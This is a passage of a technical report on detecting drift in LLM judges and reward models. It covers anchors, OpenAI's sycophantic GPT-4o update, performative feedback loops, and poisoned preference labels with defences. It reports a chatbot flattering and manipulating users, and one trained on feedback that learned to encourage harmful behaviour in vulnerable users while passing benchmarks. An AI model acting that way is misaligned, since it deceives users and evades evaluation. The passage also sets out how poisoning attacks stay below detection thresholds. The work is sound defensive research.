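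Page-Hinkley detected the new version no more often than it raised false alarms on unchanged streams. It did better on summaries, where it detected the new version in 40% of runs, with a 3% false alarm rate. Page-Hinkley is therefore a reasonable choice for large changes if the operator has enough unchanged data to set the threshold, but a subtle version change needs a more sensitive method.

### What sampled judging costs

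In the study, a grade from the strong judge cost $0.00156 and one from the cheap judge cost an eighth of that. Grading 100,000 answers with the strong judge would cost $156. In the main set-up, it would cost $19.50 to grade all the answers with the cheap judge, $46.80 to grade a 30% sample with the strong judge, and $31.20 to regrade the anchors. The total is $97.50, or 62.5% of the cost of grading every answer with the strong judge. The measured cost was about 64% with a guard window of 50, and 68–71% in the runs with a stricter judge and a window of 300. Human grades for the anchors would cost extra.

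A cheaper version, which cost 21%, sampled only 2% of answers at first and raised the rate as the main monitor's bets gained money, but it missed most product faults. Detection depends heavily on the sampling rate. Without the anchors, a fixed 10% sample detected the test fault in 2% of runs, a 20% sample in half of them and a 30% sample in 72%. Grading everything with the strong judge detected it in 98%.

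The fault affected only the helpfulness of creative writing, where the cheap judge continued to give high grades. A monitor that pooled all topics did not detect it at any of the three sampling rates, probably because a fall of 0.30 in one of six equally common topics lowers the overall average by only 0.05, which is exactly the decline the monitor tolerates.

The anchor monitor also pools its topics, which could lead to wrong verdicts. Suppose a new judge is harsher only on code. The main monitor, which watches code separately, could react quickly. The average anchor gap would move by perhaps a sixth as much as the gap on code, and for small changes the anchor monitor could need up to 36 times as many regradings as it would if the judge were harsher on every topic. The main monitor would then probably raise an alarm first, leading to the wrong verdict that the product had changed. Li accepts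 the loss of sensitivity because judge changes are likely to affect all topics, and because separate monitors would leave fewer anchors for each.

### Anchors for a reward model

For a reward model, the scorer corresponds to the strong judge and the policy to the product. Suppose the average reward falls from 1.2 to 0.9 but the anchors' scores haven't changed. The cause must then be the new prompts or answers. The policy may have got worse, or users may have started asking harder questions, and a "system" verdict would not distinguish between the two.

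If the weights are fixed, the anchors' scores can change only because of the software, the preprocessing or an unannounced replacement of the model. Testing for such a change is much simpler than with an LLM judge. Scoring 200 saved answers takes little compute, so the operator can rescore them all at once and compare each score with the recorded one. An unchanged reward model should give almost exactly the same scores, so this comparison needs no human labels and usually no betting test.

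The same reward model can give slightly different scores depending on the software that runs it. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) ran one reward model in two software systems at full numerical precision. On a graphics processor, its scores differed by at most 0.0042 between the systems. Changing the batch size, the number of answers the model processed together, moved them by at most 0.0016. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that adding filler to the left of each text instead of the right shifted a larger reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

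Real faults can be hundreds of times larger. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a reward model that gave five copies of the same text, processed together, scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. Another model gave the preferred answers an average score of 2.68 when the text was preprocessed with the wrong chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation) and 3.61 with the correct one.

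An operator could therefore rescore the anchors several times under normal conditions and set the tolerance just above the largest difference between runs. If normal differences stay below 0.005, a change of 0.3 in a single anchor is enough reason to investigate.

Comparing each anchor separately is safer than comparing averages, which can hide changes in individual scores. In one of Interconnects' tests, raising the batch size from 1 to 5 changed a model's agreement with the preference labels from 43.1% to 47.7%, while its average scores for preferred and rejected answers moved by less than 0.001. Among Li's judges, the new version graded the correctness of 30% of chatbot answers differently, but the average moved by only 0.008.

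The operator should also mix the anchors in with live answers and send them through the same software. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers for *Same Text, Different Prediction* and changed only the conditions under which they ran. For classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, changing the amount of filler to the left of the text reversed about one label in five, because it changed the position numbers of the real words. A reward model with this fault could score an answer differently depending on the length of the other answers in its batch. Anchors scored in a separate batch might never reveal the fault.

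Unannounced replacement is mainly a risk for operators who rent a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 rented language models every hour for more than four months and compared the models' probabilities for the next word or word fragment. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of the changes, and the method cannot distinguish a new model from new software.

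A fault may also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If a fault hits 16% of requests at random, a single rescored anchor will usually miss it, but 20 anchors will all miss it only 3% of the time.

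When the anchors' scores change, the version records that Liu and colleagues recommend should help the operator find the edit that caused the change. An operator who stores the weights can also check whether they have changed. If they haven't, the fault must be in the software or the preprocessing.

### Changes in people that leave the anchors untouched

Anchors with frozen human labels, like any fixed test set, cannot show that people have changed. If users came to prefer shorter answers and nothing else changed, the verdict would still be "none".

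The anchors can make an improved judge look worse. If a vendor updated an LLM judge to match users' new taste for brevity, its grades would move away from the old human labels. The verdict "judge" would be correct, but an operator who read the larger gap as lower quality might restore the outdated version. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically for this reason.

An unchanged judge can also lose accuracy on new kinds of input. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this "judge drift" too. They had LLM judges grade shopping conversations on a scale from 1 to 5, then changed the mix of conversations from mostly low-scoring to mostly high-scoring. With one prompt tuned on the earlier conversations, a judge's median error rose from 0.37 to 0.66. Old anchors would have shown no change, since neither the model nor its prompt had changed.

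Detecting this loss of accuracy takes human ratings of new items. Netflix collected about 300 a week to check its judges of recommendation texts, according to *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026).

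## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anchors can reveal an unannounced change in a scorer. But in April 2025, OpenAI changed its own reward on purpose, and the resulting version of ChatGPT flattered its users. People who tried it before its release had liked it.

### From rollout to rollback

The dates come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

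Besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published earlier that week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The May account is more specific. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, whose weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combination weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

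Results from OpenAI's offline tests and a small A/B test looked good before the launch. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

### A change in the reward's composition

Adding a signal can reverse a ranking. Suppose, as an invented example, that the primary signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w, the total reward is (1 − w) · primary + w · ratings.

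| Weight on ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Two changes that each moved 0.2 of the weight would pass when tested separately but fail when combined. Both signals still score every answer as before, and the users have not changed. The GPT-4o failure therefore came from the developer changing the composition of the reward, not from drift in a fixed reward model, and the developer knew the date of the change.

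Meta had run a similar experiment with its predictor of heart reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot. They fixed the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3, and varied the weight on hearts. A separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' choices, scored helpfulness.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
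|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A team that looked only at hearts would have released the last version. Both versions trained on hearts also produced about half as many follow-up questions, because users tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending.

### What each kind of detector would have seen

OpenAI's accounts contain no readings from drift detectors, so we can only infer how each kind would have reacted. A monitor of user approval would probably have raised no alarm before the launch, or recorded an improvement. OpenAI's monitoring over the weekend included user feedback, but the company does not say whether ratings fell or people complained in other ways.

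A classifier trained to tell new answers from old ones would probably have flagged the update, as it would any update that changed the model's tone. Rescoring anchors with each signal separately would have shown no change. Rescoring them with the combined reward would have been more useful, provided the anchors included pairs of candid and flattering answers. Staff could then have seen, before training the policy, whether the new weights ranked the flattering answers higher.

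A labelled sycophancy test of the finished model might also have raised an alarm, but it could have missed the problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

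Adding safety data to training improved benchmark scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour. An LLM judge that read conversations like those used in training did better at detecting it, but missed subtle cases, such as a chatbot that talked users out of a booking it had failed to make. GPT-4o's flattery was broad enough for staff to recognise within a weekend, so a test would have had a better chance of catching it. Even so, the test conversations should come from live traffic and cover different kinds of user.

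A growing gap between reward signals may also be a warning. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each new version, the team calculated how often reward models preferred its answers to those of the previous one. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons based on user traffic, but only 43.7% of those based on internal traffic. In a week-long live test, engagement per active user then fell by 2.9%. The team diagnosed overoptimisation and now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a warning sign.

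This supports monitoring each signal separately, but the evidence is a single failure, and the team chose the limit after seeing it. The choice of signals matters too. In a small study at Meta, the scores from a thumbs-up predictor rose from version 7 to version 12 and agreed closely with those of the main preference model, so comparing the two might have given no warning about version 12. For GPT-4o, an alarm would have required the new answers to score lower on the primary signal and higher on the ratings signal. OpenAI's explanation suggests that this happened, but the company published no scores.

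### Using thumbs as a reward after 2025

Meta's later work supports limiting the role of user ratings without discarding them. Nie and colleagues found that users often leave clarifying questions unrated and react to the final answer, so a predictor learns to score long answers above useful questions. Thumbs-up ratings also cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes. Because some kinds of conversation attract more positive ratings than others, the predictor's score can reflect the topic instead of the answer.

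They concluded that such predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They kept two, which predict thumbs-up ratings and whether the user will continue the conversation, to help rank candidate answers for the training set. User feedback still influences the model this way, but the policy has less opportunity to exploit the predictors' errors.

OpenAI's response concentrated on the decision to release. It committed to treating problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would:

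- add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
- let volunteers try some models early;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

These measures directly address the April failure, because the testers' unease would now count against a launch. They would help less with a model that slowly changes its users after release.

### When a model changes the people who rate it

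A deployed model can alter the data its successor learns from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of such feedback loops, distinguishes loops that change individuals from loops that change which groups remain in the data. Both could occur with a flattering chatbot. Some users might get used to praise and start to rate candid answers lower, while others might dislike the praise, leave, and stop providing ratings. The GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, and OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that it changed anyone's preferences.

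A feedback loop can also run through the chatbot's answers alone. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs from that month's batch of recorded conversations. On the next three batches, agreement fell to 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5%. Retraining on each new batch brought accuracy on that batch back to 72–74%. Accuracy without retraining dropped once and then stayed roughly level, which suggests differences between batches more than steadily changing taste. New chatbot versions, with new styles of answer, are one possible cause.

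*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls drift caused by a model's own predictions "performative" and all other drift "intrinsic". Its detector, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For instance, a lender could approve applicants in one income band and reject those in the next, then swap the bands after every 1,000 applications. If approvals attract similar applicants, the band being approved should grow. Drift caused by a change in the economy would be unlikely to follow the swaps.

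On simulated streams, CheckerBoard reliably detected strong performative drift and raised false alarms in at most 20% of the streams without performative drift. When ADWIN monitored a model that caused performative drift, it also detected most of that drift, but it cannot distinguish performative drift from intrinsic drift. DDM detected no performative drift because the feedback loop made the data easier to predict, which lowered the error rate. CheckerBoard failed on a card-payment dataset in which only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, and heart reactions are even rarer than that.

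DDM's failure matters most for reward models. If users grow accustomed to praise and reward it more consistently, a model trained on their ratings will seem to become more accurate. The process can end in what the literature calls performative stability, where

θ* minimises the error on D(θ*),

and D(θ*) is the data that appears once model θ* is in use. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) notes that repeated retraining can reach such a point under strict assumptions, after which the model needs no more retraining. For a flattering chatbot, this would mean users who want exactly the flattery they get. The data would have stopped changing, so a drift detector would have nothing left to find.

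### Testing for changed preferences

Randomisation offers a more direct test. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and check whether the outcomes differ between the groups. If the rates of some outcome in the two groups are a and b, they estimate that a test at the 5% level needs

N = 3.84 · [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases in each group.

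A chatbot's operator could give a random half of consenting users a warmer version for several months, then ask both groups to compare the same saved pairs of candid and flattering answers. Ordinary A/B ratings would not be enough, because each group rates different answers.

If 50% of one group and 55% of the other chose the flattering answer, the formula gives 766 people per group, each making one choice. A test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,560 people per group. For a difference of one percentage point, the formula gives about 19,200 per group, before any such increase.

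Real effects may be small. Gower-Winter and Krempl applied their test to a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. In the men's section, position affected clicks so slightly that the test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. That experiment measured immediate clicks, and a lasting change in taste could be larger or smaller. An operator would also need to decide whether it is acceptable to expose people to flattery to measure its effects. Keeping a random group on the older version during a normal release would be a milder alternative.

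### Whether to follow preferences the system created

If the test shows that a chatbot has made its users fonder of flattery, people disagree about whether the next reward model should learn this preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem with a model in which a system's actions can change how a person evaluates later actions. In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it makes him a believer, and each one after that scores +100. If the system counts Bob's reaction at each moment, converting him raises the total score once the system plans at least three steps ahead.

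This complicates OpenAI's plan, announced in its first account, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Carroll and colleagues show that planning further ahead can discourage tricks such as clickbait, which attract attention at first but eventually lose users' trust. But it also leaves more time for changes in the user to increase the system's reward.

One argument for following the new preferences is that doing so respects the person who now holds them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant soothes her worries about health, and she ends up content with fast food. Refusing her request for it would overrule what she wants now. Some systems are also supposed to change people, as a good tutor does, and a reward fixed at the start could hold users to views they have outgrown.

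The opposing argument is that a system should not get credit for approval it created by changing what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying people's expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respected their agency or shaped their wants. Retraining on fresh labels doesn't solve this, because Bob, once converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories. Keswani and colleagues would follow "legitimate" changes in preferences, such as those from careful deliberation, and ignore others. That requires knowing how each change came about, which can't be determined from ratings alone.

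Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose preferences count, and find a serious fault in each. One rule uses the preferences people would have had without the system, which prevents the system from helping them improve on those preferences. A stricter rule allows only actions that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, but in Bob's case it allows no action at all. They also show that the same mathematics can describe welcome influence in a different scenario, so no formula applied to the ratings can determine whether influence is welcome.

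OpenAI decided whether to follow users' preference for sycophancy in GPT-4o by appealing to its Model Spec, the company's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy whether or not users like it. This puts the developer's judgement above users' ratings, and a developer can be wrong about what is good for people. Retraining automatically on the new ratings isn't neutral either, because it would endorse whatever users had learned to like from the last version. An operator who finds a preference only among users exposed to a new version should keep those users' ratings out of automatic retraining until someone has decided whether to follow the preference.

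## Poisoned feedback that imitates genuine change

False ratings are most dangerous when they look like a genuine change of taste, because a drift alarm often leads to retraining. In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) set out to build a detector that ignores false drift but still follows real drift. Their classifiers adapt automatically after an alarm, whereas a reward-model team can look at the new labels before retraining.

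When the data is stable, false drift makes an adaptive classifier adjust to a change that never happened. During a real change, false drift can contradict the new pattern and slow the classifier's adaptation. It can also waste the labelling budget, because the false items look new and therefore worth sending to an expert.

### Scattered errors and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two types of attack. In an instance-based attack, the false items are unrelated to each other, such as reversed labels scattered over every topic. In a concept-based attack, they form a consistent pattern, such as a batch of ratings that all favour answers recommending one company's products.

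Scattered errors look like ordinary carelessness, and a noise filter may remove them if they are rare. A false concept is harder to filter out because similar inputs get similar labels, as they would if people really held the preference. Korycki and Krawczyk expect scattered errors to interfere with adaptation to a real change but not to cause a false alarm, while a false concept can do both.

### A network that learns to reconstruct the stream

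Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with one layer for an item's features, one for its label and a hidden layer between them. The network learns to reconstruct each item from the hidden layer. Its error on one item is

R = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)² ),

where the x values are the features, y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for every other label, and a tilde marks the network's reconstruction.

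If an item has two possible labels and the network reconstructs its features perfectly, the error R is 0.14 when the network gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, and 1.27 when it gives that label a probability of 0.1. If one in ten recorded labels is the unexpected one, the average error rises from 0.14 to 0.25. Unlike ABCD(X), the network can therefore react to changed labels on familiar inputs.

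The detector averages R over batches of 25 to 100 items and fits a straight line through the recent averages. It then tests whether the trend up to one batch helps predict the trend at the next, and raises an alarm if it does not.

Without further protection, the network would learn the false items too, so Korycki and Krawczyk changed its training in two ways. They reduced the influence of items whose loss is far from that of the rest of the batch, which helped most against scattered errors. They also added a model of noise, with a switch for each feature that disconnects it when its value looks corrupted. This helped most against false concepts. Without either change, the network did only slightly better than existing detectors.

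### First place on all 12 streams

The researchers added false data to 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million items. Six were artificial and six came from real sources, such as network intrusions and particle physics. To imitate scattered errors, they gave 5–25% of items a random wrong label. To imitate false concepts, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 artificial items. They then compared their detector with five that monitor a classifier's errors, including methods related to DDM, EWMA and STEPD.

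The new detector ranked first on every stream under both types of attack. It stayed first when only 5–30% of the items had labels. With the other detectors, scattered errors often lowered the classifier's accuracy to near chance, and false concepts lowered it below chance.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Korycki and Krawczyk scored each detector by its relative loss of accuracy, so lower values should be better, but they ranked the highest values first in their tables. Their formula for combining the five levels of poisoning also divides by the number of levels twice. No result could then exceed 0.2, yet the tables contain values up to 0.95. The ranking does fit their description of the accuracy curves, in which accuracy with the new detector did not decline sharply even when 25% of labels were false.

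The damage from false concepts is also surprisingly large. A hundred blocks of 250 items make up at most 2.5% of a stream, and on average at least 9,750 genuine items separated the blocks, which should have given an adaptive classifier time to recover. The experiments measured the classifier's accuracy but not the detector's false alarms or delays, so they do not show how often the detector identified a real change.

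### Patient attackers and small groups

The method depends on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift will become more common as the stream continues, while an attacker's false data will come in bursts and make up a small share of the items. Their experiments used false data of this kind. The label errors were also random, although they argue that an attack differs from random noise.

A patient attacker could keep up the false feedback for as long as a real change would last. If the false share of all feedback also grew as fast as it would in a real change, the detector would have no basis for filtering it out. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) also proves that some drifts escape detectors that compare windows of fixed length.

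The assumption can also cause genuine change to be mistaken for poison. Suppose 3% of a chatbot's users rely on screen readers and begin to reject answers containing large tables. Their new labels are consistent with each other, differ from everyone else's and make up a small share of the data. Robust training would limit their influence just as it limits that of poison. The detector would react late if other users later came to dislike tables, and might never react if they didn't. In that case, the reward model would go on rewarding answers with large tables, even for people who cannot easily use them.

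If an attacker and a group of sincere users submit the same labels on the same answers, no method that uses only the answers and labels can tell them apart. The operator needs other information, such as who submitted the labels or how trusted raters judge the same answers.

### Three marks of adversarial drift

Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe three marks that distinguish adversarial drift from the ordinary kind:

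- Only the malicious class of items changes.
- The change depends on the deployed model, because the attacker has studied it.
- The model's performance falls, because that is the purpose of the change.

They had a different attack in mind, in which someone probes a deployed classifier and then sends it items it wrongly accepts. A spammer who rewrites messages until they pass a filter shows all three marks, while legitimate email stays the same.

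A policy trained on a reward model's scores can show the last two marks with no attacker involved. If the reward model overrates apologies, the policy will apologise more. This change depends on the deployed reward model, since one that overrated bullet points would have led to more bullet points instead. The reward model then becomes less accurate on the new answers because of overoptimisation. An operator who took these two marks as proof of an attack would investigate users for a change that training caused.

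The marks also fit poisoned labels poorly. Preference pairs have no malicious class, and a real change of taste can be confined to one topic. An attacker who wants a reward model to favour a certain product does not need to know anything about the current model. Measured performance is also ambiguous. When false labels arrive, a frozen reward model appears to get worse because its scores don't match them, even though the scores are as good as before. The model actually gets worse after it is retrained on the false labels, when its scores may match them very well.

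### How much false preference data is enough

*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2024 in which poisoning required less than 1% of the preference pairs to be false. In the paper's own experiments, a small number of targeted label changes substantially lowered a reward model's safety score but hardly moved its chat score. A team that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss such a change.

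*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites an analysis showing that an attacker who can only add pairs must add a number proportional to the size of the original data set. This is consistent with an attack needing a fixed percentage of the data. One percent is 400 pairs in a set of 40,000 and 10,000 in a set of a million, so attacking a larger data set takes more work but not a higher percentage of poisoned pairs.

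### Limiting the damage of any one label

Since false labels are hard to identify, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, try to limit their effect without finding them. They study DPO with a simplified policy that only learns weights for fixed features of each answer. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights along the gradient, the combined push from all the pairs. Reversing one label changes that pair's push by exactly

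β · (features of the preferred answer − features of the other answer),

where β is a constant. The size of this change does not depend on which answer the rater preferred. A developer can therefore calculate it for every pair before training, even if some labels are already false.

The Trim-K method deletes the K pairs with the largest possible effect, where K is the maximum number of false labels the developer expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps these pairs but reduces their weight. In the main experiments, the weights ranged from 0.09 for the pair with the largest possible effect to almost 1 at the cut-off.

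Yang and colleagues trained on 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data and reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained policy was from one trained on clean labels. When the reversed labels were the ones with the largest possible effect, the distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K.

The benefit was much smaller against an attack aimed at a particular target policy. All the methods in that comparison penalized moving away from the starting policy. The distance was 0.130 with the penalty alone, 0.118 with Trim-K added, and 0.123 with Soft-Trim-K added.

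The method also has only a weak guarantee. If N is the number of pairs and δ is the largest possible effect among the pairs that remain, the false labels can change the average gradient by at most K · δ / (N − K). Deleting good pairs changes it too. For example, if up to 100 of 10,000 pairs are false, the 100 largest effects average 1.6 and the next is 1.5, the false labels could change the gradient by at most 0.016 without a defence. With Trim-K, the limit is 0.015 for the false labels that remain, plus up to 0.031 for the deleted pairs.

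This version of the guarantee is always looser than the limit for plain DPO, because its formula contains that limit as one of its terms. The actual harm from deleting pairs can be far lower, as the first experiment shows. But Yang and colleagues found that the defence could do more harm than the attack when only a small share of labels was false. That is a serious drawback if falsifying less than 1% of labels is enough to cause damage. The guarantee also fails if the developer sets K too low, and setting it too high discards more good data.

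The same calculation should apply to a reward model that trains only a linear scoring layer on fixed embeddings, because its Bradley-Terry penalty has the same form. Most reward models also train the underlying language model, so the exact result does not hold for them.

### Removing suspicious pairs with SAFER

SAFER looks for bad labels by their content. Shi and colleagues trained reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to convert each model's internal state into 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each feature i, they compared its total activity in the preferred answers, h⁺, with that in the rejected ones, h⁻:

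sᵢ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rare features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the strongest contrast were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

The method scores each pair using these 32 features. For each answer, it subtracts the activity of the unsafe features from that of the safe ones and divides the difference by the answer's length. It then subtracts the rejected answer's result from the preferred answer's. If a preferred refusal has a result of 0.5 and a rejected set of dangerous instructions has −0.3, the pair scores 0.8. With the label reversed, it would score −0.8. Removing the lowest-scoring pairs before training improved the reward model's safety score.

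This filter would also remove sincere disagreement. For example, raters might once have wanted the model to refuse any question about drug doses but now prefer a factual answer. If the features still class the refusal as safe, the new pairs score low, and the filter deletes the evidence that preferences have changed. The features also come from a reward model trained on the same kind of data, so they may be unreliable if that data was already poisoned. It would be safer to send the lowest-scoring pairs to trusted raters than to delete them.

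### Why 1% is almost invisible in the total

An operator could hope to notice false labels through the reward model's disagreement rate. Suppose the model normally disagrees with 30% of labels and an attacker reverses 1% of them at random. Of the reversed labels, 70% used to agree with the model and now disagree, while 30% do the opposite. The new rate is

0.99 × 30% + 0.01 × 70% = 30.4%.

To detect a change from p₁ to p₂ with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, each of the two windows needs about

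n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labels. For 30% and 30.4%, that is about 207,000. At 50 labels a day, filling one window would take more than eleven years. Even if every reversed label had previously agreed with the model, the rate would rise only to 31%, and each window would need about 33,000 labels.

Pooling all the labels dilutes the signal from the false ones, and grouping the labels can concentrate it. The table covers the case where the same number of false labels all fall within one group, such as a topic, a set of accounts or a period of time.

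| Group's share of all labels | Disagreement in the group | Labels needed from the group | Labels needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.4% | 207,000 | 207,000 |
| 10% | 34% | 2,130 | 21,300 |
| 2% | 50% | 90 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 70% | 21 | 2,100 |

These figures are for a single group the operator chose in advance. Testing 50 equal-sized topics, each at the stricter 0.1% level, would take about 200 labels per topic, or 10,000 in total, which is still a twentieth of the number needed for the overall rate.

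Counting disagreements by account can reveal even more. Suppose 1,000 accounts each submit 100 labels, and ten of those accounts reverse every label. An honest account would disagree with the reward model about 30 times, and a false one about 70 times. A limit of 50 disagreements would catch nearly all the false accounts, with only a 2% chance that at least one honest account would reach it.

Honest raters also differ, though. If their true disagreement rates vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, roughly 40 honest accounts would also reach the limit, four times the number of false ones. An unusual account is therefore a reason to check its labels rather than delete them. Grouping by account also fails if each of the 1,000 accounts submits one false label, and grouping by topic fails if the false labels cover every topic.

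### Visible at 20%, hidden at 10%

Stan and Napoletano (2026), in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, tested a way to track individual contributors, using councils of three language models that discuss a question before the council answers. They estimated how often each member supported each possible answer when a given answer was correct. From these rates, they calculated a weight for each member. In the simplest case, a member who is right with probability μ gets the weight

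w = ln( μ / (1 − μ) ).

The log-odds of being right are 0.85 for a member who is right 70% of the time and −1.39 for one who is right 20% of the time. With these as weights, a vote from a member who is usually wrong counts as evidence for the other answer. When two of the three members argued for wrong answers on true-or-false questions, majority voting was right 37% of the time, while a weighting based on each member's full pattern of errors was right 89% of the time.

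The weights are reliable only if the period used to estimate them is representative. When the two members behaved well during that period and turned hostile afterward, a simpler version of the method was right only 17% of the time, because it gave them more weight than a plain vote would.

Stan and Napoletano therefore also measured how far the members' error patterns moved between an earlier labelled window and a new one. If a member supports the correct answer to true-or-false questions 70% of the time in one window and 60% in the next, the distance is 0.10. The table shows the average distance at different levels of contamination, which is the share of the new window in which the two members had already turned hostile.

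| Contamination | Distance from the clean window |
|---|---|
| None (two clean half-windows compared) | 0.033 |
| 10% | 0.036 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 30% | 0.105 |
| 100% | 0.358 |

At 20% contamination, the distance was more than twice what chance produced between clean windows. At 10%, it was barely above the chance level, so the change could have gone unnoticed. This comparison is slightly too cautious because the clean half-windows contained fewer labels than a full window. The distance grew almost in proportion to the contamination, so 1% would have produced a distance of only about 0.004. Chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so it would take roughly 80 times as many labels to make 1% even as detectable as 10% was here.

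An operator could track human raters in the same way, by comparing their choices with those of trusted raters, but should not reuse the negative weights. The council's questions had correct answers, so reversing the votes of a member who was usually wrong could be useful. A rater who usually disagrees with the majority may want something different, and reversing that person's votes would train the reward model to give lower scores to what they want.

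### Checking where labels come from

An operator can make all these comparisons by recording where each label came from, which could include the account, the time, the contractor, the version of the rating form and the source of the prompt. The checks below are inferences from the arithmetic and the council experiments, neither of which included a test of them on human preference data.

A team could hold new labels in a separate store until it has compared them by account, topic and date. If a group of labels stands out, trusted raters can judge a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the original labels. Agreement with the new labels would be good evidence that the change is real. Disagreement would be weaker evidence of poisoning, because the raters may not share the tastes of the people who gave the labels. The raters who check the screen-reader users' labels would have to include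 people who use screen readers.

Hidden test pairs can reveal accounts that reverse all their ratings. If honest raters give the expected answer 95% of the time, an honest account will get about one in 20 test pairs wrong, and a reversing account will get about 19 wrong. An account that gives false ratings on only one topic would pass unless the test pairs covered that topic.

Limiting each account's share of the training data does not require detecting poisoned feedback. If no account may supply more than 0.1% of the pairs, falsifying 1% takes at least ten accounts. Recording which account supplied each label also lets the operator retrain later without any given account's contributions.

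Tighter rules for new accounts would make it harder to create many at once, but they can also delay the detection of genuine change. Newcomers to Chatbot Arena were stricter than earlier arrivals had been, so an operator who excluded them for several months would have learned about the change in standards later. An operator could instead hold newcomers' labels for review and have trusted raters check a sample, which would preserve evidence of such a change.

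## Finding the cause of an alarm

Holding suspicious labels for review gives an operator time to find out why they changed. The cases so far suggest a method, since each separated causes by keeping some things the same while others changed.

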